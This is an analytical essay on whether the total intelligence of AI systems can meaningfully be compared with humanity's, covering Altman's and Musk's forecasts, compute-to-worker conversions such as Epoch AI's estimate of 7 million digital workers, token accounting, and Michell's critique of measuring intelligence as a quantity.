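# Measuring AI and human intelligence as totals: whether the comparison means anything

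## The claim that AI supplies more intelligence than humans

Comparisons of artificial and human intelligence usually set one system against one person, as when a chess program plays a grandmaster. Another kind compares totals, setting everything that the world's AI systems do, or could do, against everything that people do. People who make this comparison usually conclude that AI supplies more intelligence than humans, or will within a few years. They base this on a total intelligence equivalent, which expresses the whole capacity or work of AI systems as a number of human workers or minds.

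The claim can be about all kinds of thinking or about a single trade. In software engineering, which adopted AI early and quickly, the claim is that AI already supplies more engineering intelligence than all human engineers combined.

### The public statements

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the general claim at the India AI Impact Summit on 19 February 2026. According to the transcript on Dailymotion, he said that if OpenAI was right, by the end of 2028 data centres could hold "more of the world's intellectual capacity" than exists outside them. He called the statement extraordinary and granted that OpenAI could be wrong, but he thought the idea deserved serious consideration.

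Taken literally, "outside" in Altman's forecast covers phones and laptops as well as people. The Core (2026) printed his sentence with its condition, while Forbes India's *Data centres to hold more intellectual capacity than humans by 2028* replaced "outside" with human minds. Altman repeated the forecast on 11 March 2026 at a summit of the investment firm BlackRock, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*, also paraphrased it as a comparison with human capacity. Altman very likely meant that comparison, though he did not state it explicitly.

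Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, made a similar forecast in an interview that The Economist published on 23 July 2026. Nairametrics (2026) quotes him: "I think AI may exceed the sum of human intelligence in around five years." That would be around mid-2031. The Economist's description of the interview video, *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), uses "expects" where Musk said "may".

Musk had made a five-year forecast before. In April 2024, he guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025, and smarter than every human on earth within five years (Fortune, 2024). "Every human" can mean each person separately or all of them combined. If he meant all of them combined, his date has moved from 2029 to 2031. Fortune added that Musk's forecasts are often premature, especially where he has a product to sell. Altman also has a product to sell, and he made his March forecast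 to infrastructure investors.

Both men moved within a sentence or two from the total to forecasts about how good one system can get. Altman went on to describe a superintelligence that could run a major company better than any executive, or do better research than the best scientists. Musk next said that AI would be able to do everything better than humans, "apart from being human, perhaps". These forecasts could come true even if the total of machine intelligence stayed small.

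The published statements closest to the software form of the claim are about code and tasks. Fortune (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted in January 2026 that AI might handle most or all of software engineering from start to finish in six to twelve months. Boris Cherny, who leads work on Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, told Fortune that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the code across the company. Neither compared total machine intelligence with total human intelligence, so it takes several further steps to conclude from their remarks that "AI supplies more software engineering intelligence than humans."

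### Four things the claim can mean

Altman's word was "capacity". Read that way, the total covers everything AI systems could do if all the suitable hardware ran them at once, whether or not anyone had work for them. Estimates of the number of digital workers start from capacity in this sense. One digital worker is the amount of running AI that matches one human's working day on tasks AI can do. Capacity can grow quickly without new buildings. At the BlackRock summit, Altman said the cost of getting the same answer to a hard problem had fallen about 1,000-fold in some 16 months, between OpenAI's first reasoning model and GPT-5.4, its latest at the time (Rev transcript, *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*). By his figure, the same budget could buy about a thousand times as many such answers by the end of that period.

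The work AI systems actually do is less than the work they could do, because it excludes the unused capacity of idle chips and the tasks that nobody thought to give a machine. It is roughly what an AI company bills for, and it includes answers that the customer threw away.

A claim about AI's share of output is about how much of the work produced in a year, such as programs or translations, came from AI. Checking it requires agreement on what to count, but no measure of intelligence. A large share does not necessarily mean much extra output. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) estimates that AI wrote 29% of new functions in Python, a common programming language, in the United States, and that this raised quarterly output by 3.6%.

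Finally, the claim can be about the quality of the best single system. Altman and Musk both ended up making this version of the claim. The comparison is between one system and the best person at some task, so the number of copies doesn't matter.

An invented example shows how much these measures can differ. A firm employs 100 engineers, who each draft 4 software fixes per working day. It also rents enough hardware to run 300 copies of an AI system, each of which can draft 4 fixes a day, but on an average day it finds suitable work for only 75 copies. Reviewers accept 360 of the 400 human drafts and 150 of the 300 AI drafts. The accepted AI fixes average 60 lines, compared with 20 for the engineers' fixes. When the worst fault of the year takes the firm's service down, the best engineer finds the cause and no copy of the AI system does.

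| Measure | Engineers | AI | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity (possible drafts per day) | 400 | 1,200 | AI |
| Work actually run (drafts per day) | 400 | 300 | Engineers |
| Share of output, in accepted lines per day | 7,200 | 9,000 | AI |
| Share of output, in accepted fixes per day | 360 | 150 | Engineers |
| Best single system (worst fault of the year) | Solved | Unsolved | Engineers |

Managers at this firm could correctly report that AI supplies three times the engineering capacity of the staff, that it writes 56% of the code, or that people make 71% of the fixes. If a firm instead had an AI system better than any engineer, but only enough hardware to run one copy, the pattern would reverse, with AI leading in quality but supplying far less capacity than the staff.

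### Tokens, benchmarks and IQ

The invented firm could count fixes, but total human intelligence has no such obvious unit. People who discuss it tend to use one of three measures made for other purposes.

A token is the unit of text that a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next) reads and writes. A token is about three quarters of an English word, so a page of 300 words is about 400 tokens. Token counts have a true zero and can be added, so two such pages hold twice as many tokens as one. But they measure only the amount of text. A small model and a large one can both use 400 tokens on the same question, and one of them can be wrong. Altman made a related point at the BlackRock summit when he explained that the cost of tokens depends on the size of the model and the amount of reasoning that goes into them.

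A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. The Gradient Institute describes one, made of software problems, on which the best models solved about a third of the problems in mid-2024 and roughly 95% two years later. The score nearly tripled, but that ratio depends on which problems the test-makers chose, so it doesn't show that ability nearly tripled. Suppose the set has 300 problems, the older model solves the easiest 100, and the newer model solves 285, including those 100. If the easiest 100 are removed, the older model scores zero out of 200 and the newer one scores 185, so the ratio goes from almost three to infinity although neither model has changed. The newer model still ranks above the older one, and most users of a benchmark need only that ranking.

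IQ is a person's standing on mental tests relative to a reference population, on a scale that puts the average at 100. On most modern tests the formula is

IQ = 100 + 15 × (raw score − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation,

where the standard deviation is a measure of how widely scores in the group spread around their mean. Take a test on which the reference group averages 40 points with a standard deviation of 8. Someone with 48 points lies one standard deviation above the mean and has an IQ of 115; someone with 56 points has 130. Had the group averaged 48 points with the same spread, the first person would have an IQ of 100 for exactly the same answers.

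IQ is a deviation score: it measures distance from an average and has no zero that stands for "no intelligence". An IQ of 0 would be nearly seven standard deviations below the mean. So a person with an IQ of 140 isn't twice as intelligent as a person with an IQ of 70, and two people with IQs of 100 don't have a combined IQ of 200. Adding up IQ points for the whole world gives absurd results. If humanity is the reference group, eight billion people average 100 by construction, and their total is 800 billion whatever they can do. Psychologists could have set the average at 0 without losing any information, and then the human total would be zero and a single AI system scoring slightly above average would exceed it.

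### What the claim has to assume

The claim that data centres full of machines hold more total intelligence than humanity requires several assumptions. Intelligence must be a quantity, with a single number for each system that can be compared between humans and machines. These amounts must add up across copies, and tests must be able to measure them. For the total to matter outside the data centre, capacity must also turn into work done.

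The four readings depend on these premises to different degrees. A comparison of capacity, or of work actually run, needs all of them except the last. A share of output needs none of the premises about intelligence, since it only counts products. The claim that one system is better than every human at a given task requires only a fair test of that task, not a total.

Altman gave two reasons to think of intelligence as a quantity. He told the BlackRock audience that every model provider's business would come down to selling tokens, and that people would buy intelligence "on a meter", like electricity or water. He also recalled that the scaling laws OpenAI published some years ago showed a close correlation between the resources that go into a model and its intelligence. This correlation is evidence that some property of the models grows in an orderly way as developers spend more on them, but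 it does not establish that the property is intelligence. The meter is weaker evidence, because things can be sold in units that do not measure them, as when concert halls sell music by the seat.

Giving each system a single intelligence score is harder to defend. The progress Altman described in India, from trouble with high-school mathematics to research-level mathematics in little more than a year, was in one subject. In Fortune's article on AI-written code, Nolan (2026) reported the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's view that the models make "subtle conceptual errors", over-complicate code and leave dead code behind. To give a single score to a system that is very good at proofs but poor at program design, somebody has to decide how much weight each skill gets. A mathematics department and a software firm would need different weights.

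The same difficulty arises in comparing humans with machines. Jephte Ioudom, the founder of a software consultancy, told Nairametrics that Musk's forecast was an overstretch because the human brain is complex and no two brains are the same. This argument is weak, since people also differ in weight and their weights can still be added. It is stronger if minds differ in kind, so that one mind's contribution cannot substitute for another's. In that case "the sum of human intelligence" is as poorly defined as the machine total Musk compares it with.

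Adding up the output of a model's copies works for tasks that split into separate pieces. If one copy answers a question in a minute, a million copies answer a million questions in that minute. Hard problems often don't split this way. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam argues that more AI agents working in parallel bring speed, but that their gains on harder problems diminish very quickly and may stop altogether. If so, millions or even billions of copies of today's models would still struggle to make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems. Naam concedes that the experimental data are sparser than he would like and that the diminishing returns may change. Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, doubts that the point matters much while each new model is so much more capable than the last. However, his reply concerns the quality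 of single systems and doesn't address whether the intelligence of copies can be added. A thousand average mathematicians do not amount to one great one either, so a fair comparison would have to discount both the AI and the human totals.

After giving its benchmark figures, the Gradient Institute cautions that a clearly described problem in a curated test is easier than an ambiguous request inside a sprawling, undocumented system. Defenders of totals could respond by building tests that look more like the job. But a test that looked exactly like the job would measure work done, and the comparison would no longer depend on inferring an amount of intelligence from a score.

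Even if AI's total capacity were measured correctly, it might have little effect on the world. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. According to IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?*, lines of code rose by 741% when developers worked with agents that write code alongside them, while releases of finished software rose by 20%. In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI shrinks the execution stage of knowledge work, which comes between deciding what to make and delivering it, but that more capable models alone will not automate the other two stages. If they are right, AI could hold most of the capacity for writing software while people still determine how quickly it is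 released.

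## Converting computing power into human workers

Estimating how much of the capacity for some kind of work AI holds requires converting computing power into a number of human workers. Every such estimate starts with a supply, such as the arithmetic a company's chips can do in a day or the number of tokens its models write, and divides it by the amount needed to do what one person does in a working day. The result is a number of digital workers. The amount per person is usually the less reliable of the two inputs, because human work isn't measured in tokens.

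### Epoch AI's estimate of October 2025

Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) did this division for one company in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* They wrote for Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, and were interested in economic growth. If a shortage of labour limits growth, and AI can fully replace human workers, then a company that doubles its chips every year also doubles its workforce every year. Judging how close the world is to that requires knowing how many workers today's chips could supply.

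They estimated OpenAI's supply of tokens in two ways. The first began with hardware. Epoch AI put OpenAI's stock at the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s (the H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip) and assumed that 44% of it, about 480,000, ran models for users, while the rest trained new models or ran experiments. Chips that serve a language model do only part of the arithmetic they could do in theory, and Epoch assumed between 5% and 30%. That comes to about 10^25 operations a day. A model performs about two operations per token for each of its active parameters, the adjustable numbers it uses to produce that token. Epoch guessed that GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, had 50 to 300 billion of them. So

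operations per token = 2 × (50 to 300 billion) = 100 to 600 billion

tokens per day = 10^25 ÷ (100 to 600 billion) = 17 to 100 trillion.

Epoch gave the range as 10 to 100 trillion.

The second method started from usage. ChatGPT handled 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, 5.8 times as many as a year earlier, and at that rate of growth it would have reached about 4 billion by September. At 4,000 tokens per message, that makes 16 trillion tokens a day. Epoch added 25% for the API, through which other companies' software calls the model, for a total of 20 trillion. The figure of 4,000 tokens is the doubtful part. It amounts to ten pages of text per message, much more than a typical chat reply shows on the screen, so much of it would have to be reasoning that users never see.

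Epoch then combined the two results into a median of 19 trillion tokens a day and checked this against about 35 trillion a day at Google. But the Google figure is based on the 980 trillion tokens a month its models processed in July 2025, which would normally include input as well as output. If nine tenths of those tokens were input, Google's models generated about 3 trillion a day, and the check supports the estimate much less than it seems to.

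For the human side, Epoch started with the speed of thought, since people think far more words than they say or type. At 380 words a minute, an eight-hour day comes to about 182,000 words, or roughly 240,000 tokens:

19 trillion ÷ 240,000 ≈ 80 million workers.

This assumes that a token of human thought is worth as much as a token from GPT-5. Epoch therefore tried a second conversion, based on software tasks from METR, an organisation that times skilled people on such tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI systems. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for what took a person an hour. A working day of such tasks takes eight times as much, 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and

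19 trillion ÷ (0.8 to 8 million) ≈ 2.4 to 24 million workers.

Combining both conversions gave a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million, a roughly 750-fold range. The median is almost the same as METR's tasks alone would give, since the geometric mean of 2.4 and 24 million is about 7.5 million. The 7 million figure therefore mostly reflects results on short, well-defined software problems.

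Epoch called the calculation speculative and said that OpenAI could not do the jobs of 7 million employees, because people can do many tasks that AI can't do with any amount of computation. The calculation also left out how fast the systems run. The exchange rate between human and machine tokens varies by task, so one rate can't be right for all work. For example, GPT-5 translates a text with far fewer tokens than a person would need at thinking speed.

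The number is still informative within those limits. An engineer is paid $50 to $100 for an hour of debugging that would cost $1 to $10 in GPT-5 tokens. Seven million digital workers would be a small share of the world's workforce but far more than the staff of the leading AI companies, which Epoch put at around 10,000 people. If a company assigned all its digital workers to AI research and they could do it, they would outnumber the humans 40 to 1 even at the low end of the interval.

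### Dividing by the brain

An older method skips tokens and asks how many brains the hardware could match. It needs an estimate of the brain's own computation, and the usual figure is 10^15 operations a second. Joseph Carlsmith proposed it in 2020 in a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. He thought it more likely than not that this much computation could do what a brain does, given the right software, which he warned might be very hard to create. For OpenAI's hardware, with 86,400 seconds in a day, the method gives

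10^25 ÷ (10^15 × 86,400) ≈ 116,000 workers.

Epoch AI rounded this figure of 116,000 to 100,000 and described it as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate of 7 million. The correct factor is about 60. A factor of 500 would fit an estimate of 50 to 60 million. The subtitle of the article by Denain and colleagues includes the phrase "tens of millions of digital workers", so the 500 may be left over from a draft with a higher median.

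Even a 60-fold gap overstates the disagreement between the two estimates, because the brain calculation counts 24 hours of brain activity per worker, while the token calculation counts eight hours of work. If three workers share each simulated brain in eight-hour shifts, the brain-based estimate rises to about 350,000 workers and the gap falls to 20-fold.

The remaining gap reflects how little computation GPT-5 uses. At human thinking speed it would write about 8.4 tokens a second, which takes 0.8 to 5 trillion operations a second by Epoch's figures. That is between 200 and 1,200 times less than the 10^15 estimated for the brain. The brain method would suit a machine that needed as many operations as a brain to do a person's job. Current models do some parts of the job with far fewer, and for the parts they can't do, the number of operations doesn't matter. The token method is therefore better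 for comparing work, although a lower estimate for the brain would narrow the gap between the two methods. At 10^14 operations a second, the brain method gives ten times as many workers as it does at 10^15.

### What counts as one worker

Two web essays reached totals close to Epoch's 7 million, but the agreement is accidental because their totals cover the whole world's chips and Epoch's covers only one company's.

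*Compute as People* tries to explain why such capable AI has had so little effect on the economy. In METR's software tests, about $80 spent on a model did about 13 hours of human work, or roughly $6 per hour. The essay estimates that $6 also pays for half an hour on an H100, so one H100 does two hours of expert work per hour on the tasks that models already solve. Nvidia's installed chips were equivalent to about 4 million H100s at the end of 2024, so running all of them would supply about 8 million hours of work every hour. The essay concludes that AI could add about 1% to the existing billion knowledge workers, even if it could do every white-collar task.

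*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* estimates that global computing power could support 6.8 million digital employees in early 2026. Each one is an agent (a model that works through a task in many steps using software tools) that generates 100 tokens a second for 40 hours a week. The essay assumes there are 6 million H200s, the successor to the H100, and that 60% of them serve users. After an allowance for idle capacity, a group of eight H200s generates about 1,500 tokens a second, enough for 15 employees.

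Both essays treat a machine that could run all week as a single worker. A week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40 of them, so one machine covers 4.2 full-time jobs. Correcting for this changes only the definition of a worker, but it raises the 8 million workers in *Compute as People* to about 34 million, or 3.4% of the billion, and the 6.8 million digital employees to about 29 million.

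Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, did include the factor of 4.2 but did not use tokens per person. They estimated how many chips the industry can build from the high-bandwidth memory that suppliers will ship from 2025 through 2027, since this memory limits production. Then they multiplied by the number of agents that one chip can run at once. They found that agents using the most capable models would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. Dividing by 4.2 gives roughly 33 to 167 million agents running at once. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the same chips would run about 1.9 billion agents, which would work as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees.

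Li and Bye say that they compare only hours, and that agents can work much faster than people but with varying quality. They also doubt that there will be enough work for so many agents, which could leave capacity unused. If the output of a fifth of the hardware were sold at today's API prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. The leading developers' revenues would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027, even if they kept growing fivefold a year.

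A multiplier for speed or quality can outweigh every other factor in the calculation. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* suggests that on code and documents each digital employee could be worth 10 to 100 people who work without AI. At that rate, 6.8 million digital employees would be equivalent to 68 to 680 million people. The essay predicts no advantage on tasks that require clicking through desktop programs, because agents need 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as people. It attributes the high multiplier to direct access to software and parallel work, but doesn't derive it from a measurement.

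AI forecasters also use headcounts to judge how quickly AI could speed up its own development. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that companies would be able to run perhaps 100 million human-equivalents soon after building human-level AI. He assumed that a person's inner monologue runs at about 100 tokens a minute, a fifth of Epoch's rate. At that rate, OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens would equal nearly 400 million workers instead of 80 million. The *Compute Forecast* for the AI 2027 scenario predicts that a leading company will use 6% of its computing resources to run about 1 million copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027. That would equal the thinking of 50 million people, if the copies' work can be added together.

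Forecasts of this kind often assume that a company will run millions of copies on the cluster that trained the model. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* objects that a research company also needs chips for experiments, and a chip running a digital researcher can't run that researcher's experiment at the same time. The scenario's 6% leaves chips for experiments, unlike a forecast that gives the whole cluster to researchers.

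In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse depend less on a headcount because they rely on growth rates. They argue that AI research effort is growing far faster than human research effort, so total effort will surge once AI effort is about as large as human effort. If the conversion from computing power to workers is wrong by the same multiple every year, the estimated growth rate is unaffected, but the estimated date at which AI catches up changes.

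| Estimate | Hardware | One worker is | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denain and colleagues | OpenAI, autumn 2025 | Thinking speed and METR's tasks, combined | 7 million (0.4 to 300 million) |
| Brain method | The same | 10^15 operations a second, all day | 116,000 |
| *Compute as People* | World, end of 2024 | Half an H100 | 8 million |
| *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* | World, early 2026 | An agent writing 100 tokens a second | 6.8 million |
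| Li and Bye | World, chips built 2025–2027 | 40 hours of running time a week | 140 to 700 million |
| AI 2027 | 6% of one company, end of 2027 | A copy at 50 times thinking speed | 1 million |

The two essays also make different predictions, although they start from nearly the same total. *Compute as People* predicts that AI will match the number of knowledge workers in 2027, assuming the cost of running a model keeps falling at least tenfold a year. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* predicts that this will happen in 2030, because developers will spend the savings of 2026 and 2027 on making agents more capable, which would keep the price of a digital employee high.

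### Tokens read and tokens written

Most of the tokens an agent uses are tokens it reads. At every step it rereads the whole record of the task so far, then writes a little more. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps, and at each step it writes 500 tokens and gets 1,500 tokens back from a tool, so the record grows by 2,000 tokens a step. By the end, the agent has written 50,000 tokens and read 2,000 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 99) = 9.9 million, almost all of which it had already read at an earlier step.

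In practice, too, agents read far more than they write. *Compute as People* cites a study of RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, in which agents read about 29 million tokens and wrote about 499,000 in an average eight-hour run, a ratio of about 58 to 1. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* models agents at ratios of 25 to 1 and 128 to 1. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, agents used 7.3 trillion tokens in August 2026 on a seven-day average, against 1.4 trillion for people. However, Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that more than 85% of the agents' tokens came from cached prompts, which are texts whose processed form the system keeps in memory so it doesn't have to process them again.

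Cached reading takes much less computing power than fresh reading, so *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* counts it as zero. But the cache takes up scarce memory, so the number of agents a chip can serve depends on its memory as well as its arithmetic capacity. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li calculates that the capacity of the world's chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their raw capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Much of the difference comes from Nvidia's newer chips.

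Li's growth figure measures what the chips could potentially deliver. According to the Russian article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the index behind it assumes requests with 262,000 cached tokens and about 1,000 new ones, and doesn't account for how well the software runs. When Epoch checked the calculation against a real model, Kimi K3, the chips delivered about half the predicted throughput. An estimate of the number of agents based on such calculations could be too high by a similar factor.

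A total that mixes reading with writing can make AI's output look dozens of times larger than it is. The human total depends just as much on what is counted. Thompson (2026), in *Output per frontier AI model*, credits each person with 20,000 words a day, or 213 trillion tokens a day for 8 billion people. He also quotes a speaker who estimated in December 2025 that one AI company produced roughly 10 trillion tokens a day, about 5% of the human total. Counting eight hours of thought per person at Epoch's rate instead would make the human total nine times higher and reduce the company's share to about 0.5%.

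### The break-even point for software

The same method can test the claim that AI supplies more software engineering capacity than all human engineers. The tokens that AI would need to write each day are

tokens needed = number of developers × tokens per developer-day.

This calculation uses 30 million developers, a round number chosen for illustration. If a developer's day of work is worth 0.8 million tokens, the low end of the range from METR's tasks, AI must produce 24 trillion tokens a day to match all of them. At 8 million tokens, the high end, it must produce 240 trillion. OpenAI's estimated daily output for all purposes in autumn 2025 was below both totals.

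That output has probably grown since. Epoch AI later used the power capacity OpenAI disclosed for its data centres to estimate that the company had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, up from the 1.1 million used to estimate 19 trillion tokens a day. If tokens grew in proportion, OpenAI would now generate about 29 trillion a day. The table shows what share of each supply would have to go to software for AI to match 30 million developers. Above 100%, the company's whole output would not be enough.

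| Tokens written per developer-day | Basis | Needed per day | Share of 19 trillion | Share of 29 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240,000 | Human thinking speed | 7.2 trillion | 38% | 25% |
| 499,000 | Agents on RE-Bench | 15 trillion | 79% | 51% |
| 0.8 million | METR's tasks, low end | 24 trillion | 130% | 82% |
| 2.9 million | An agent writing 100 tokens a second | 86 trillion | 450% | 290% |
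| 8 million | METR's tasks, high end | 240 trillion | 1,300% | 820% |

The RE-Bench row assumes that an agent achieves in an eight-hour run what a developer achieves in a day, which token counts alone can't establish. It also leaves out the tokens that agents read. Including the 29 million that each agent read raises the requirement from 15 trillion to 885 trillion tokens a day. That larger number should be compared with totals of processed tokens, such as Google's 980 trillion a month. Comparing it with the 19 trillion tokens that Epoch estimated OpenAI's models write would make AI look far short of capacity, while comparing Google's processed tokens with the 15 trillion would make AI look far ahead.

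If OpenAI, which is only one supplier, produces a fifth of the world's AI tokens, the total is about 147 trillion a day. At 0.8 million tokens per developer-day, AI would match the developers by devoting a sixth of its output to software, but at 8 million even its entire output would fall short. If developers can use only half of what the agents produce because some attempts fail, every requirement in the table doubles.

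The claim is much easier to meet if we count hours. Thirty million developers work about 1.2 billion hours a week. The 6.8 million agents in *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* could run for 1.14 billion hours a week, so by early 2026 the world's chips could nearly have matched the developers' hours if they had run only coding agents. Li and Bye estimate that 4% to 21% of the capacity from chips built through 2027 would be enough to match those hours. But this count includes hours that agents spend on bugs without making progress.

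The assumed number of tokens per developer-day affects the result most. Basing that number on the high end of METR's tasks instead of on thinking speed multiplies the requirement by 33. By comparison, doubling the number of developers doubles the requirement, and OpenAI's larger stock of chips cut the required shares by about a third. Two analysts who assume the same chips and the same developers can therefore disagree about whether AI passed the mark some time ago or is still far short of it.

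The 33-fold disagreement is equivalent to only a few years of growth. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, a rate that would close a 33-fold difference in just under three years. At the 4.6-fold growth that Li calculated for running agents, it would take 2.3 years. These estimates assume that the growth continues and that a day's work keeps taking the same number of tokens. Epoch expects growth in the capacity to run agents to slow, because the move from the H200 to the GB300 brought an unusually large eightfold gain per chip, and the next step is expected to bring only a 2.2-fold gain. If developers also give agents harder work that takes more tokens per day, reaching the break-even point will require more capacity.

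## Whether intelligence is a quantity that can be added

Multiplying the number of AI copies by what one copy can do gives a total only if what one copy can do is a quantity and the amounts add when copies are combined. Temperature, for example, is a quantity, but combining two objects does not add their temperatures.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

An ordinal scale ranks things without giving the distances between them. The Mohs scale orders minerals from 1 to 10 by which scratches which, and any other numbers in the same order would rank them equally well. Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, points out that corundum, at 9, is about twice as hard as topaz, at 8, while diamond, at 10, is about four times as hard as corundum.

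On an interval scale, equal steps represent equal differences, but the zero is arbitrary. A rise from 10 to 20 °C is the same change as a rise from 20 to 30 °C, and each is a rise of 18 °F. But 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C, since the same two temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50.

A ratio scale also has a true zero. Four kilograms is twice two kilograms, and converting both to pounds leaves the ratio unchanged.

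Comparing the totals of two groups of different sizes requires a ratio scale. Suppose ten people score 100 each on an interval scale and twenty AI copies score 60 each. The copies lead 1,200 to 1,000. If the test-makers subtract 40 from every score, which an interval scale allows, the people lead 600 to 400.

### Michell's argument

A test can produce numbers without measuring a quantity. Michell (1997), in *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*, argued that psychologists had neglected this possibility for more than a century. He held that an attribute is a quantity only if larger amounts of it consist of smaller ones, as a length of 5 metres consists of a length of 2 and a length of 3. Any two different amounts must differ by a further amount of the same attribute, and combining parts in another order or grouping must give the same whole. Two more conditions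 rule out gaps. The mathematician Otto Hölder proved in 1901 that if an attribute has this structure, any amount of it is some real number times any other, which gives "twice as much" a meaning.

Whether an attribute has this structure is an empirical question. Michell calls answering it the scientific task, and argues that psychologists skipped it and went straight to the instrumental task of building instruments that assign numbers. Gustav Fechner, who founded the measurement of sensation in the nineteenth century, took the smallest difference people could notice as his unit and counted units. That works only if differences in sensation add up as lengths do, which an experiment could check. Suppose a listener judges the step in loudness from sound A to B equal to the step from D to E, and the step from B to C equal to the step from E to F. If the steps add up, the listener must also judge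 the step from A to C equal to the step from D to F, but might not do so. Charles Spearman, a pioneer of intelligence testing, tested how many abilities he needed to explain people's scores, but not whether any of those abilities was a quantity.

Michell puts much of the blame on the psychologist S. S. Stevens, who in 1946 defined measurement as assigning numerals to objects or events according to rule. Michell found definitions of measurement in 44 psychology books, and 39 of them used some version of this one. Shalizi observes in *Measurement in Psychology* that by this definition social security numbers are measurements of people. Michell described the profession's attitude as an "intellectually pathological defence mechanism" in his *Reply to Kline, Laming, Lovie, Luce and Morgan* (1997), though the logical point doesn't depend on whether that diagnosis is fair.

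Two people with IQs of 70 would make one of 140 only if an IQ of 140 consisted of two amounts of 70, and if putting the people together also added their amounts. The first condition requires a true zero, which IQ lacks, and an additive structure, which by Michell's account psychologists haven't tested for. The second condition is independent of the first. Michell notes that density and temperature are quantities even though joining two objects need not add up their densities or temperatures, and Michell (2004), in *History and Philosophy of Measurement*, counts the acceptance of such quantities as one of the advances in the understanding of measurement. So even a perfect ratio scale for individual intelligence wouldn't show that two people have twice as much of it as one. Two people who can't solve a problem separately may not be able to solve it together either.

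Some psychologists answer that their methods do test whether ability is a quantity. They use the Rasch model, in which the odds that a person solves a problem equal the person's ability divided by the problem's difficulty. If Ana's odds on one problem are 3 to 1 and Ben's are 1 to 1, her odds must be three times his on every other problem too. On a harder problem where Ben's odds are 1 to 4, Ana's must be 3 to 4, and real answers can contradict that. *Scientific Measurement*, a reply to Michell from this school, argues that the model therefore tests the hypothesis that people take for granted when they simply add up marks.

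A good fit would be better evidence that ability is a quantity than a sum of marks is, and it would give some meaning to saying that Ana has three times Ben's ability. However, the model fits equally well if ability is defined as the logarithm of that number, and the logarithm has no true zero. The model also describes people working alone, so it doesn't predict what Ana and Ben could solve together.

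### Altman's logarithm

Altman treated intelligence as a quantity in his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*. He wrote that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. By this rule, every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence.

Brock objects that Altman assumes intelligence lies on a single scale where equal steps are equal amounts, and he cites Michell on the need to establish such a structure first. He makes the same objection to Aschenbrenner, who compared successive GPT models to a preschooler, an elementary schooler and a smart high-schooler. School grades may mark a sequence of changes in children rather than distances along one dimension. Brock is right that those who assume intelligence is a quantity bear the burden of proof. But his argument doesn't show that it isn't one, and he says he has no robust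 definition of intelligence to offer.

Even if Altman's formula were exactly right, it wouldn't justify adding scores together. With resources in dollars and logarithms to base 10, a model that cost $1 million scores 6 and one that cost $1 billion scores 9, or 1.5 times as much. In cents, the scores are 8 and 11, and the ratio falls to 1.375. Only the difference of 3 stays the same, so the formula yields an interval scale at best. Adding the scores would also lead to absurd results. A billion dollars could buy one model with a score of 9 or a thousand $1 million models with a combined score of 6,000, so anyone who wanted to maximise total intelligence would build many weak models rather than one strong one.

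Altman doesn't recommend this, because he thinks the value of intelligence rises much faster than intelligence itself. In the same essay, he calls the socioeconomic value of "linearly increasing intelligence" super-exponential. If so, one slightly better model can be worth more than many copies of its predecessor, and a sum of intelligence would be a poor guide to what AI is worth. He also asks readers to imagine 1,000 or 1 million software agents as junior coworkers, which is a headcount and doesn't depend on the logarithm.

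### The comparison with temperature

Defenders of intelligence scores can reply that useful scales often begin as orderings. People ranked things as warmer or colder long before physicists understood temperature, and they used thermometers for generations before William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed an absolute scale in 1848. If they had waited for proof that temperature was a quantity, they could not have collected the evidence for it. Michell grants that this evidence is entirely indirect, so intelligence doesn't need direct evidence either.

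Two kinds of evidence established temperature as a quantity. First, thermometers filled with different fluids disagreed slightly between their fixed points, and physicists worked out which fluids gave consistent readings. Second, they found laws connecting temperature with other quantities. For example, doubling the absolute temperature of a thin gas in a sealed container doubles its pressure, and the greatest possible efficiency of a heat engine depends on the ratio of two absolute temperatures. These laws fix the scale's zero and the relative size of its steps, because stretching one part of the scale would break them.

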